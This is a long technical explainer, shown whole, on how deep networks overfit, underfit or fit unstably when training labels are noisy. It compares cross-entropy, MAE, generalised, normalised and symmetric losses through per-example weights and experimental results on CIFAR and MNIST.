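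Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, proved that a network can fit wrong labels before it learns the true pattern when the ratio is very small (below 1/n under their assumptions). Their data form four clusters, with one class at both ends of a line and the other class at both ends of a second line at right angles to it. No single straight boundary separates the classes, and the pushes from opposite ends of a line largely cancel. After one update on the full training set, a two-layer network fits every label, correct and wrong, but its test accuracy is close to 50%. Xu and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for the same kind of data, but with a stronger signal, had found a stage at which the network predicted the true classes without fitting the wrong labels.

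The errors also have to be scattered. Both proofs that correct labels are learned first assume random label flips, and wrong labels that push the model in the same direction can reinforce each other just as correct ones do.

The role of optimisation is less clear. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* argues that full-batch training favours wrong labels because every update pushes the network towards the same wrong labels, whereas small batches keep changing which ones are present. But full-batch training alone cannot cause a reversal, since both of those proofs use it too. To measure its contribution on the arithmetic task, researchers would need to train the same networks on the same sums in small batches. The starting parameters can matter as well. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite experiments in which specially constructed starting parameters made normally easy examples much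 harder to learn from the same data.

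## How do the curves show underfitting, and why do noise-tolerant losses cause it?

The training and test accuracy curves of an underfitted network are both low, and they stay close together because the network has learned very little that applies only to the training set. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with several losses, without adding any wrong labels. With cross-entropy, the network reached 99.97% accuracy on the training images and 71.02% on the test images. With mean absolute error (MAE), which other researchers had recommended for noisy labels, it reached only 10.32% and 9.85%. The gap between the curves was about 29 points for cross-entropy and about half a point for MAE, so choosing the run with the smaller gap would have meant choosing a far worse model.

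When some training labels are wrong, the test curve of an underfitted network lies slightly above its training curve. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a 100-class dataset are wrong, and that a network predicts the true class for 10% of all images, mislabelled or not. Its predictions match 10% of the correct labels and, by chance, about 0.9% of the wrong ones. By the accuracy identity, its noisy training accuracy is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.9%, or about 6.4%, compared with 10% on a clean test set. The sign of underfitting is that 6.4% is far below the 1 − ρ ceiling of 60%. The order of the curves isn't enough to identify it, because a perfect classifier also scores higher on the test set (100% against 60%).

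Every network has low training and test accuracy in its first few updates, so low curves indicate underfitting only once they have levelled off or training has ended. The curves alone don't show whether the network is too small, the learning rate is wrong, or the loss is unsuitable. Ou and Zhang could rule out the network's size as the cause because the same network fitted almost every training label when trained with cross-entropy. Low average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes.

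### Why some losses tolerate symmetric noise

A noise-tolerant loss has the same ideal solution with or without certain kinds of label noise. The standard example is mean absolute error (MAE). For each training example, MAE adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. If p is the predicted probability of the given label, the total is 2(1 − p). The formulas below use 1 − p because the factor of 2 doesn't affect which model is best.

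MAE is a symmetric loss, meaning its values for all K possible labels of an example add up to the same constant, whatever the network predicts. The K probabilities sum to 1, so the K values of 1 − p sum to K − 1. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With two classes, its values sum to 1.39 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and to 4.62 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that symmetric losses tolerate symmetric noise, as Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) recount in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. The proof needs only a few lines. Let L be the loss on an example's true label, and let C be the constant sum, so that the losses on the K − 1 wrong labels add up to C − L. The example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ρ and receives each wrong label with probability ρ/(K − 1). Its expected loss is therefore

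(1 − ρ) × L + ρ/(K − 1) × (C − L)

= (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × L + ρC/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every model, and the factor in front of L is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K. Under that condition, the model with the lowest expected loss on the true labels also has the lowest on the noisy labels.

With ten classes, the limit is a noise rate of 90%, at which all ten labels are equally common in every class, so the labels carry no information. At a noise rate of 40%, the factor is 0.56, so differences in loss between models shrink but the order of the models doesn't change. For pair-flip and other class-dependent noise, the theorem needs further conditions. One is that the best model has zero loss on clean data, which is impossible if the classes overlap.

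This guarantee gives MAE less of an advantage than it seems to. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) showed that cross-entropy's ideal solution also predicts the right classes under symmetric noise, as long as the true class is still the most common label. In theory, then, both losses lead to the same predicted classes, though neither guarantees well-calibrated probabilities. Their very different learning curves must come from whether and how training approaches the ideal solution.

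### How much weight each example receives

Ou and Zhang explain the difference by rewriting each loss as a weight on every example. They start from the margin, Δ, which is the score of the given label minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. A higher margin means a more probable label:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, a loss pushes the margin up with a strength equal to the absolute value of its slope with respect to p, times p(1 − p).

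- For cross-entropy, the loss is −log p and its slope has size 1/p, so the weight is **1 − p**.
- For MAE, the loss is 1 − p and its slope has size 1, so the weight is **p(1 − p)**.

Both losses push the scores of an example in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push.

| Probability of the given label (p) | Cross-entropy weight | MAE weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (equal probabilities, 1,000 classes) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
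| 0.01 (equal probabilities, 100 classes) | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 (equal probabilities, 10 classes) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Cross-entropy thus pushes hardest towards wrong labels that the network considers improbable, while MAE hardly pushes towards them at all.

Ou and Zhang measured the effect on the deliberately bad human labels for CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, correctly labelled images received on average 0.53 times the weight of mislabelled ones, and test accuracy was 28.5 points lower than with clean labels. With MAE, they received 1.32 times the weight, and test accuracy was 10.4 points lower.

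An untrained network gives every label a low probability. If it starts by giving all classes the same probability, MAE's weight is 0.09 with 10 classes and 0.0099 with 100, while cross-entropy's weight rises slightly, from 0.9 to 0.99. A real network starts with unequal random scores, which makes the problem slightly worse. Ou and Zhang put the average starting margin on CIFAR-100 at about −5.1, which corresponds to a p of 0.006. MAE therefore gives little weight to correct labels that the network hasn't learned yet, as it does to wrong labels, because both have low probability.

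Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) arrived at the same explanation in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* by comparing an untrained network's scores with the range of scores where MAE has a useful gradient. The two overlap substantially with 10 classes, much less with 100, and almost not at all with 1,000.

### Testing the explanation

If a large number of classes causes the underfitting, MAE should do well on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. It did in Ou and Zhang's runs, reaching 98.67% accuracy in training and 91.93% on the test set, compared with 99.98% and 92.96% for cross-entropy. They also estimated that, averaged over the whole of training, MAE's updates were about 11 times weaker than cross-entropy's on CIFAR-10 and about 310 times weaker on CIFAR-100.

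This comparison alone can't show that small weights cause the underfitting, because CIFAR-100 is also a harder task. Changing the weights while keeping the network and data the same gives stronger evidence. Ou and Zhang stretched MAE's weight curve so that a typical image started with a weight of about 0.1 instead of 0.006. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 3.69% to 70.97% with clean labels, from 1.29% to 60.57% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 2.09% to 54.70% with human labels at a similar noise rate.

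They also tried 400 classes from WebVision, a collection of photographs whose labels come from web searches. Ordinary MAE scored 0.25%, the same as random guessing. The stretched version scored 71.87% and cross-entropy 70.16%, although each figure comes from a single run.

Staats and colleagues used a simpler correction. During training, they added a constant to the given label's score, large enough to raise its average starting probability to 0.15. This made MAE do better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, even without label noise. Ou and Zhang tried almost the same correction, which they called "shift", and got 68.57% accuracy, slightly below cross-entropy, so the advantage may depend on other training settings. MAE recovered from near-total failure in both papers. However, neither corrected loss remains symmetric with more than two classes, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

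The multi-class unhinged loss shows that a symmetric loss doesn't have to cause underfitting. It is the average of all the class scores minus the score of the given label. With K classes, its gradient with respect to the label's score always has magnitude 1 − 1/K, however improbable the model considers the label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* compared it with MAE and cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Without noise, the unhinged loss reached 74.65% accuracy, close to cross-entropy's 77.25%, while MAE reached 16.74%. With 40% symmetric noise, the unhinged loss reached 59.90%, cross-entropy 47.75% and MAE 7.29%. The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so the researchers had to normalise the scores to keep them from growing without bound.

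MAE fails on CIFAR-100 partly because it learns slowly. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with MAE on clean CIFAR-100 labels for 2,000 epochs, and its best test accuracy was 38.29%. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs. Ou and Zhang's schedule lowered the learning rate towards zero over 200 epochs, so training effectively stopped before most examples had reached the range in which MAE gives them much weight.

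### Normalised losses at 60% noise

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a simple way to make other losses symmetric. They divide the loss on the given label by the sum of the losses on all K labels. The normalised losses for the K labels then always add up to 1, so the theorem also applies to normalised cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, again training ResNet-34 for 200 epochs. With cross-entropy, the network clearly began to overfit after about 25 epochs. With normalised cross-entropy, it did not overfit, as expected from the theory, but its test accuracy was even lower than with cross-entropy. With MAE, it failed to converge. They found the same underfitting when they changed the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the number of epochs.

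Multiplying the loss by a constant didn't solve the problem either. It helped normalised cross-entropy slightly after epoch 150, but MAE still failed. The weights above may explain why. With 100 classes, MAE's weight at p = 0.5 is 25 times its weight at the start, so an update size that suits the start of training is likely to be far too large once some examples approach p = 0.5. With ten classes, the ratio is less than 3.

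Hu and Ma (2026) later repeated the comparison at the same noise rate in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. Test accuracy was 23.00% for cross-entropy and 14.59% for its normalised version. Both scores are low, but cross-entropy overfits while its normalised version underfits, and the training curve distinguishes the two. A network that scores 14.59% on the test set without memorising anything would match only about 6% of the noisy training labels, while the training accuracy of one that memorises them eventually exceeds the 40% ceiling.

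Normalised cross-entropy underfits for a different reason from MAE. In Ou and Zhang's runs on clean CIFAR-100 labels, it reached 31.64% training accuracy and 29.67% test accuracy. Its updates were strongest at the start, as with cross-entropy, but then weakened much faster. The cause is the sum in the loss's denominator. With three classes and a probability of 0.5 for the given label, the normalised loss is 0.20 if the other two classes have 0.25 each. If they have 0.49 and 0.01, the loss drops to 0.12, although the given label's probability has not changed. Training can therefore lower the loss without learning the label, and the growing denominator also shrinks later updates. Ma and colleagues also blame the denominator, but they state that it is largest when the other probabilities are equal, when it is actually smallest.

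### Compromises between fitting and ignoring

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a family of losses between cross-entropy and MAE, which they call generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1

At q = 1, the loss (1 − p^q)/q is 1 − p, or MAE. As q approaches 0, p^q is approximately 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, or cross-entropy. The weight on each example is p^q(1 − p). With 100 equally probable classes (p = 0.01) and q = 0.7, the weight is 0.039, about four times MAE's weight and a twenty-fifth of cross-entropy's.

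For q below 1, the loss is only approximately symmetric. Zhang and Sabuncu proved a limit on the resulting harm under symmetric noise. On clean labels, the expected loss of the ideal noisy solution exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

ρ(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ρK))

For ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the limit is 0.11, and the loss on one example can range from 0 to 1.43. At q = 1, the limit is zero, matching the result for MAE.

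They also trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with several values of q. On clean labels, a higher q made learning slower and final accuracy lower. On noisy labels, a higher q delayed overfitting, and at 20% noise a q of 0.8 prevented it for the whole run. They chose q = 0.7 for their main experiments. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, this gave a test accuracy of 61.77%, compared with 48.20% for cross-entropy and 9.03% for MAE.

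The compromise did worse when the wrong labels came from similar classes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu also flipped 40% of the labels in each of five classes to a similar class, such as truck to automobile. Generalised cross-entropy then scored 76.74%, below cross-entropy's 80.11%. They suggest that the network becomes confident in some of these wrong labels, so a loss that relies on its confidence no longer filters them out.

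Ma and colleagues took another route and added two symmetric losses together. The sum is also symmetric, so it keeps the guarantee. They combine an "active" loss, which only raises the probability of the given label, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes:

loss = α × normalised cross-entropy + β × MAE

Ou and Zhang object that the two categories depend on how the formula is written. MAE is passive when written as a sum of differences over all classes but active when written as 1 − p, although both versions train a network identically. They instead use the weights to explain why the combination works. Normalised cross-entropy is strongest at the start, when MAE is weakest, and MAE strengthens as normalised cross-entropy weakens. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, the combination reached 92.30% training accuracy and 68.28% test accuracy, far above either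 loss alone. The explanation based on weights is better because it doesn't change with the notation and it predicts when each loss will help.

The table gives Ma and colleagues' test accuracies on CIFAR-100 under symmetric noise, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | No added noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.89% | 41.40% | 22.15% | 7.58% |
| Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | 69.00% | 58.94% | 45.18% | 16.18% |
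| Normalised cross-entropy + MAE | 68.75% | 59.22% | 48.06% | 25.50% |

Both compromises lower accuracy by about two points on clean labels and raise it a great deal on noisy ones. Part of the gain comes from comparing networks after cross-entropy has had time to memorise the wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu instead reported accuracy at the epoch with the best validation score. At 60% noise, cross-entropy reached 37.41% and their own loss reached 53.16%, a difference of about 16 points, compared with 23 in Ma and colleagues' table.

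The combined loss also needs tuning. Ma and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 1 for CIFAR-10, but α = 10 and β = 0.1 for CIFAR-100. This difference is consistent with the weight calculation, in which MAE contributes little at the start of training when there are many classes.

### Starting MAE from a memorised solution

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether MAE makes a network prefer the true labels to the wrong ones, as one might infer from the theorem. They used MNIST with symmetric noise at rates of up to 50% and a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. Trained with cross-entropy, the network fitted nearly all the given labels within 500 epochs, and clean test accuracy fell. Trained with MAE from random starting parameters, it levelled off with high test accuracy, which looks like the robustness expected from the theorem.

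Olmin and Lindsten then trained with MAE again, but started from the parameters that cross-entropy had reached after 500 epochs. The curves now resembled those of the memorising network, and the MAE training loss was lower than in the runs from random parameters. They conclude that the runs from random parameters had become stuck in local minima, solutions that small parameter changes can't improve though better ones exist elsewhere. The apparent robustness therefore came from where training started and stopped, not from where the loss is lowest.

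The theorem doesn't rule this out because its proof compares models on their expected loss over all the labels that each image might have received. A real training set contains only one label for each image, and a large network can fit those labels. At a noise rate of 30%, a classifier that is certain of every true class has an MAE of 1 on each mislabelled image and 0 on the rest, or 0.3 on average. A network that has memorised every label has an MAE of 0, so memorisation is the best possible solution on the training set.

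MAE's weights also help explain why the network stays wherever it starts. The weight p(1 − p) is close to zero both when the network has not fitted a wrong label (p near 0) and when it has memorised it (p near 1), so the example hardly affects training in either case.

### The learning rate can reverse the ranking

Ou and Zhang trained networks on MNIST with symmetric noise at a constant learning rate and for much longer than usual. MAE eventually overfitted to the wrong labels, as cross-entropy did. Raising or lowering the learning rate also made cross-entropy look robust. A lower rate slows training, so the run ends before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Ou and Zhang attribute the effect of a higher rate to its larger steps, which regularise the network more strongly and so make it less prone to overfitting.

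Their explanation for the late overfitting again uses the weights. With MAE, a well-learned, correctly labelled image at p = 0.999 has a weight of 0.001, while a mislabelled one at p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.0099. The mislabelled image now has about ten times the weight, although both weights are small. Over enough updates at a learning rate that never falls, these small effects can add up. A schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero ends training before that happens.

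The learning rate schedule also matters on harder datasets. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* reports results on CIFAR-100 under two schedules, one that lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training and one that keeps it constant for 95% of training and then divides it by ten. At 40% class-dependent noise, cross-entropy scored higher than the unhinged loss under the gradual schedule (45.49% to 42.56%), but the unhinged loss scored higher when the rate was held constant until the late drop (64.84% to 49.08%).

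The results for the paper's own mixture of the unhinged loss and MAE also depended on the schedule. At 60% symmetric noise, the mixture was 10 points ahead of generalised cross-entropy under the gradual schedule and slightly behind it under the other. A ranking of losses from a single schedule is therefore weak evidence that one loss is more robust than another.

### Late declines in the compromise losses

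The compromise losses can also overfit if training goes on long enough. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, without data augmentation (random changes to the training images that make them harder to memorise). After 100 epochs, generalised cross-entropy had a test accuracy of 64.79%, barely above the 62.38% that earlier researchers reported for cross-entropy in the same set-up, while MAE had 74.31%. MAE did better than generalised cross-entropy here, unlike on CIFAR-100, because with only ten classes it learned enough of the task, and it resisted the wrong labels for longer.

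Hu and Ma's curves from July 2026 show that the problem remains in more recent losses. They plotted test accuracy on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noisy labels for generalised cross-entropy and for a newer combined loss that includes normalised cross-entropy. With both losses, accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off in some settings and fell in others later in training, which Hu and Ma attribute to gradual overfitting. A noise-tolerant loss can therefore produce the rise and fall typical of memorisation, though later and less steeply than cross-entropy does.

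Hu and Ma propose losses with two parts. The first, target separation, subtracts a fraction of the losses on all other classes from the loss on the given label. If the fraction is 1/(K − 1), the result is symmetric and matches, up to a constant factor, the construction in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*.

The second part, binary reduction, compares the given label with each of the other classes in turn. If the label has probability u and another class has probability v, the comparison depends on u/(u + v). When u is small, as it is for a wrong label that the network hasn't yet fitted, even a small rise in v changes this ratio a lot. Hu and Ma suspect that memorising one wrong label often also raises the probabilities of several unrelated classes, and they designed binary reduction to penalise that.

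They built two losses in this way, one from an exponential function (BEF) and one from a quadratic function (BQF). On clean CIFAR-100 labels, BQF scored 71.46%, within 0.1 points of cross-entropy, so it showed no sign of underfitting. With 60% symmetric noise, it scored 57.02%, compared with 46.11% for generalised cross-entropy and 23.00% for cross-entropy. The best earlier loss in the comparison reached 56.30%, but the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that BQF is better, because the standard deviation across BQF's three runs was 0.75.

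The gain was clearer with 40% class-dependent noise, where BQF scored 60.32% and the best earlier loss scored 56.72%. On human labels for CIFAR-100, the lead shrank to 0.4 points (59.81% against 59.44%). Hu and Ma used mostly the same settings across noise types, so the gains don't depend on tuning the loss to each one. But they didn't compare BQF with the mixture of the unhinged loss and MAE published two months earlier, which scored 56.42% with 60% symmetric noise and 59.41% on human labels in its own paper.

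## What does unstable fitting look like, and can one model overfit and underfit at once?

In unstable fitting, a network's predictions keep changing between epochs without settling, which makes its accuracy curves jagged. A test curve can also look jagged because the test set is small. If the predictions themselves are unstable, the updates may be too large, or the correct and wrong labels may be producing conflicting updates.

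### Three causes of a jagged curve

A test set is only a sample, so measured accuracy differs by chance from accuracy on all possible images. For a network with true accuracy *a* and a test set of *n* images, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. With 500 images and an accuracy of 60%, it is 2.2 points.

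Not all of this error makes the curve jagged, because developers normally reuse the same test images after every epoch. An unusually hard set of images lowers the whole curve, and accuracy changes between epochs only when predictions switch between right and wrong. If *d* of the *n* test images switch and each is equally likely to go either way, accuracy typically moves by (√*d*)/*n*. When a tenth of the images switch, that is 1.4 percentage points for a test set of 500 and 0.3 percentage points for one of 10,000.

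Researchers check whether a dip is due to chance by repeating the run with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Chance dips occur at different epochs in different runs and largely disappear when the runs are averaged. Repeated runs can't correct an error that comes from the test set itself, because they all share it, so correcting it requires more test images.

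With noisy labels, the random draw of wrong labels can also differ between runs. In most of their MNIST runs, Baygorrea and Gomes changed this draw and the starting parameters together, so either could explain a difference between runs. They separated the two in nine further runs, which paired each of three draws of wrong labels with each of three sets of starting parameters.

*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) reports that a network trained with MAE on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, reached 78.50% accuracy with clean labels and 48.76% with 10% noise, then partly recovered at higher noise rates. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain why accuracy improved as noise increased. Training may have failed at 10%, and repeating the run with other seeds would help to show whether it did.

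Updates that are too large make a network overshoot the minimum of its loss. Suppose the loss is w²/2 for a single parameter w, so each update multiplies w by 1 minus the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.5, w goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, approaching the minimum at 0. At 1.9, it goes from 1 to −0.9 to 0.81, jumping back and forth across the minimum as it approaches. Above 2, it moves further away with each update.

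If fitting is unstable, lowering the learning rate should make the curve smoother. But a lower rate also delays memorisation, which can itself smooth the curve, so the two runs should be compared at the same noisy training accuracy rather than at the same epoch. Lowering the rate can also help explain a lasting decline in test accuracy. When Baygorrea and Gomes gradually lowered it during training, the final networks were still 38.3 points below their best test accuracy on average, compared with 40.3 points at a constant rate. Large steps late in training therefore explain very little of that decline.

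To test whether conflict between correct and wrong labels causes the instability, researchers train the same network on the same images with clean labels. If the instability disappears, the wrong labels were responsible. If researchers can relabel only a small sample, the useful comparison is with the same sample under its original labels, because a smaller training set can itself make training less stable.

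### Counting the predictions that change

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) measured instability directly in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. Their main measure, prediction changes, is the number of training examples whose predicted class differs between two successive epochs. It doesn't require true labels, and it counts changes that may not show up in accuracy. If 1,000 predictions go from right to wrong and 1,000 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but there are 2,000 prediction changes.

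They also used k-epoch learning, which counts the correctly labelled training examples that the network has classified correctly in each of the last *k* epochs. If a network's predictions for a dog photograph over six epochs are cat, dog, dog, dog, cat, dog, the photograph contributes three prediction changes. With *k* = 3, it counts as learned only at epoch 4. Calculating k-epoch learning requires knowing which labels are correct.

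Yuan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% symmetric noise and observed three stages. At first, prediction changes and test error both fell. After test error reached its minimum, the network began to fit many of the wrong labels, and both measures rose. Finally, test error levelled off, while prediction changes fell again and settled as the network memorised individual labels. The researchers use the first minimum in prediction changes as a signal to stop training.

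In the middle stage, the network's predictions over eight epochs were unstable for more than half of the correctly labelled examples. Yuan and colleagues argue that a few difficult images can't account for so much instability, and that fitting wrong labels damages what the network has learned about the correct ones. However, stability over eight epochs is a strict test. If a network had a 90% chance of classifying an image correctly at each epoch, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time. The result therefore doesn't mean that the network was wrong about most of these images at any one epoch.

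Large steps are unlikely to explain the middle stage. The learning rate was constant, so a change in it could not have triggered the rise. In further runs at a tenth of that rate, test accuracy at the first minimum was still within half a point of the run's best. The middle stage can be absent when few or no labels are wrong, or when strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting the wrong ones.

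Baygorrea and Gomes found a similar dip and second rise on MNIST with a much simpler network. They also compared how often predictions changed for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. Over the first ten epochs, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had more changes than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 55% to 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Over the first 50 epochs, the figure was 93% at a noise rate of 20% and 88% at 40%. Most of the early changes were therefore part of learning the task, and the later ones were concentrated among the mislabelled images. At 80% noise the figure was only 66%, so the changes were spread more evenly over both groups.

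The network sometimes stops predicting a mislabelled image's true class and predicts some third class before it memorises the wrong label. This happened to many images at 80% noise, where the share of mislabelled images predicted as a third class peaked at 36%, after the network had memorised 10% of the wrong labels but before it had memorised 50%.

### Easy and hard classes

A network can overfit some classes while it underfits others. In *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 120 epochs, once with clean labels and once with 40% symmetric noise. They plotted a separate test curve for each class.

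In both runs, accuracy differed widely between classes at epoch 10. By epoch 100, the differences were fairly small with clean labels but still large with noisy labels, where final accuracy was about 60% on cats and over 90% on frogs. Accuracy on birds and cats was up to 20 points lower than with clean labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to underfitting. Accuracy on frogs and automobiles fell between epochs 50 and 100, which they attribute to overfitting.

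Overfitting could also cause low test accuracy on cats, because memorising wrong labels on cat photographs would make the network worse at recognising cats. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at the training photographs correctly labelled "cat". The network gave "cat" an average probability of only about 0.5 on these. A network that had memorised them would give nearly 1, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence that the network had learned too little. At 40% noise, only 60% of cat photographs are labelled "cat", so a network that had learned the task perfectly and memorised nothing would give "cat" a probability of 0.6.

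Wang and colleagues conclude that underfitting of the hard classes reduced overall accuracy more than overfitting of the easy ones, because the late falls in accuracy on the easy classes were fairly small. With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 0.9 points, so confirming a small fall in any one class would take repeated runs. The 30-point difference between cats and frogs is far too large to be sampling error. The conclusion depends on the training set-up. In the MNIST experiment with the same noise rate, overall test accuracy fell by 30.6 points from its peak, so overfitting was clearly the larger problem there.

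Wang and colleagues propose symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of MAE to cross-entropy. With their settings for the class-wise experiment, an example whose given label has probability p gets a weight of (1 − p)(0.1 + 6p). This weight is largest at p ≈ 0.49, almost exactly the average for correctly labelled cats under cross-entropy, whereas cross-entropy's own weight is largest near p = 0. With the new loss, class accuracies ranged from about 75% to 95%, and the average probability of "cat" on the correctly labelled cats rose to 0.95.

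### When the average looks healthy

Suppose that a test set contains 900 frogs and 100 cats, and that accuracy changes as follows between two epochs.

| | Frogs (900) | Cats (100) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 97% | 40% | 91.3% |
| Epoch 100 | 95% | 58% | 91.3% |

The network gets 18 more frogs wrong and 18 more cats right, so overall accuracy stays at the same high level and training appears to have settled. If it is getting more frogs wrong because it has started to memorise wrong labels, it is overfitting on frogs while still underfitting on cats, and no single stopping point is best for both. Separate accuracy curves for frogs and cats would show these opposite changes, although the cat curve would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 points.

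*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* contains a more extreme case without label noise. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, networks trained with MAE and generalised cross-entropy both scored about 67%, only six points below ordinary cross-entropy. They reached that score by predicting the same class for every image, because about two-thirds of the test images belong to that class.

### Rare classes

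Networks often learn rare classes late even when all the labels are correct. In most datasets in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), training accuracy on the rarer class first fell to 0% and rose only after the network had learned the common class. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) trained a network on two common and two rare classes of MNIST digits, and accuracy on the rare digits began to improve only after 100 updates. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss made the network learn the common and rare digits at about the same time.

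If some labels are also wrong, the network may start to memorise them before it has learned the rare classes. Stopping early then leaves the rare classes underfitted, while continuing allows more memorisation. Giving rare classes extra weight also becomes riskier, because it increases the influence of any wrong labels in them.

Unusual but correctly labelled images can have losses as high as mislabelled ones. To separate the two better, *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) ranked CIFAR-10 images by the first epoch at which the network had predicted the given label *k* times in a row. At 40% symmetric noise, 96.4% of the 15,000 images that took longest were mislabelled, compared with 75.7% of the 15,000 with the highest loss. But all classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so this result doesn't show how well the ranking would protect rare classes.

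Wrong labels can hurt common classes more than rare ones. In *CARE*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a network already trained on images paired with text, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes were ten times as common as others. Compared with training on true labels, having half of the labels wrong lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 79.6% on the common classes (6.6 points) and from 82.9% to 78.8% on the rare ones (4.1 points). The earlier training may have helped on the rare classes, since CLIP didn't have to learn them from a few noisy examples alone.

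Li and colleagues also found that correcting labels can reduce accuracy. One automatic method lowered the noise rate from 50% to 25%, but overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. Their own method left slightly more labels wrong (28%) but corrected more of those in rare classes, and accuracy rose to 80.9%. They explain that training used the corrected labels to estimate how common each class was and adjust the loss, so errors in the rare classes distorted the adjustment for every class. Consistent with this, the first method reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on the common classes and by 1.8 points on the rare ones.

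## Why do both extremes predict badly on new data?

A network that has barely trained predicts badly because it hasn't learned the task. Training it until it fits all its labels also leads to bad predictions, because it then fits one finite set of noisy labels too closely. The labels still contain enough information to classify well, since under symmetric noise at ρ = 0.4 the true class is by far the most common label.

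### Symmetric noise leaves the most likely class unchanged

Suppose that an image belongs to class i with probability gᵢ. For a clear photograph, one of these probabilities is close to 1. For a badly written digit, they might be 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9". Under symmetric noise with K classes, the image gets the label i in two ways. Either its true class is i and the label stays the same, which has probability (1 − ρ)gᵢ, or its true class is another one and the label changes to i, which has probability (1 − gᵢ)ρ/(K − 1). Adding the two gives

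noisy probability of class i = (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × gᵢ + ρ/(K − 1)

Olmin and Lindsten state this as a lemma. The noise multiplies every class's true probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the noisy probabilities are a flattened version of the true ones. The factor is the one from the proof for symmetric losses, and it is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so the classes keep the same order from most to least probable.

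With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.56 and the constant is 0.044. For the badly written digit, the probability of "4" falls from 0.7 to 0.43, that of "9" falls from 0.3 to 0.21, and that of each of the other eight digits rises from 0 to 0.044, so the best guess is still "4".

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest probability. By the lemma, symmetric noise preserves these ties, so it doesn't move the boundaries. Olmin and Lindsten show that this remains true if the noise rate varies between images, for example because people mislabel blurred ones more often. Their result requires only that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and that each image's noise rate is below (K − 1)/K.

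Pair-flip noise can move the boundaries between classes. If a digit has probability 0.55 of being a "4" and 0.45 of being a "5", and 40% of the labels in every class move up by one, its noisy label is "4" with probability 0.33 and "5" with probability 0.49. Even a perfect model of the noisy labels would then choose the wrong class.

With unlimited data and symmetric noise, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy would lose no accuracy, but it would be less confident than it should be, giving a probability of 0.6 to digits that are perfectly clear. Olmin and Lindsten found nearly this result in a small experiment with 5,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes, using a separate validation set to decide when to stop training early. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered the network's accuracy on clean test points from 99.2% to 98.4% and made its predictions visibly less certain.

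### What changes with a finite training set

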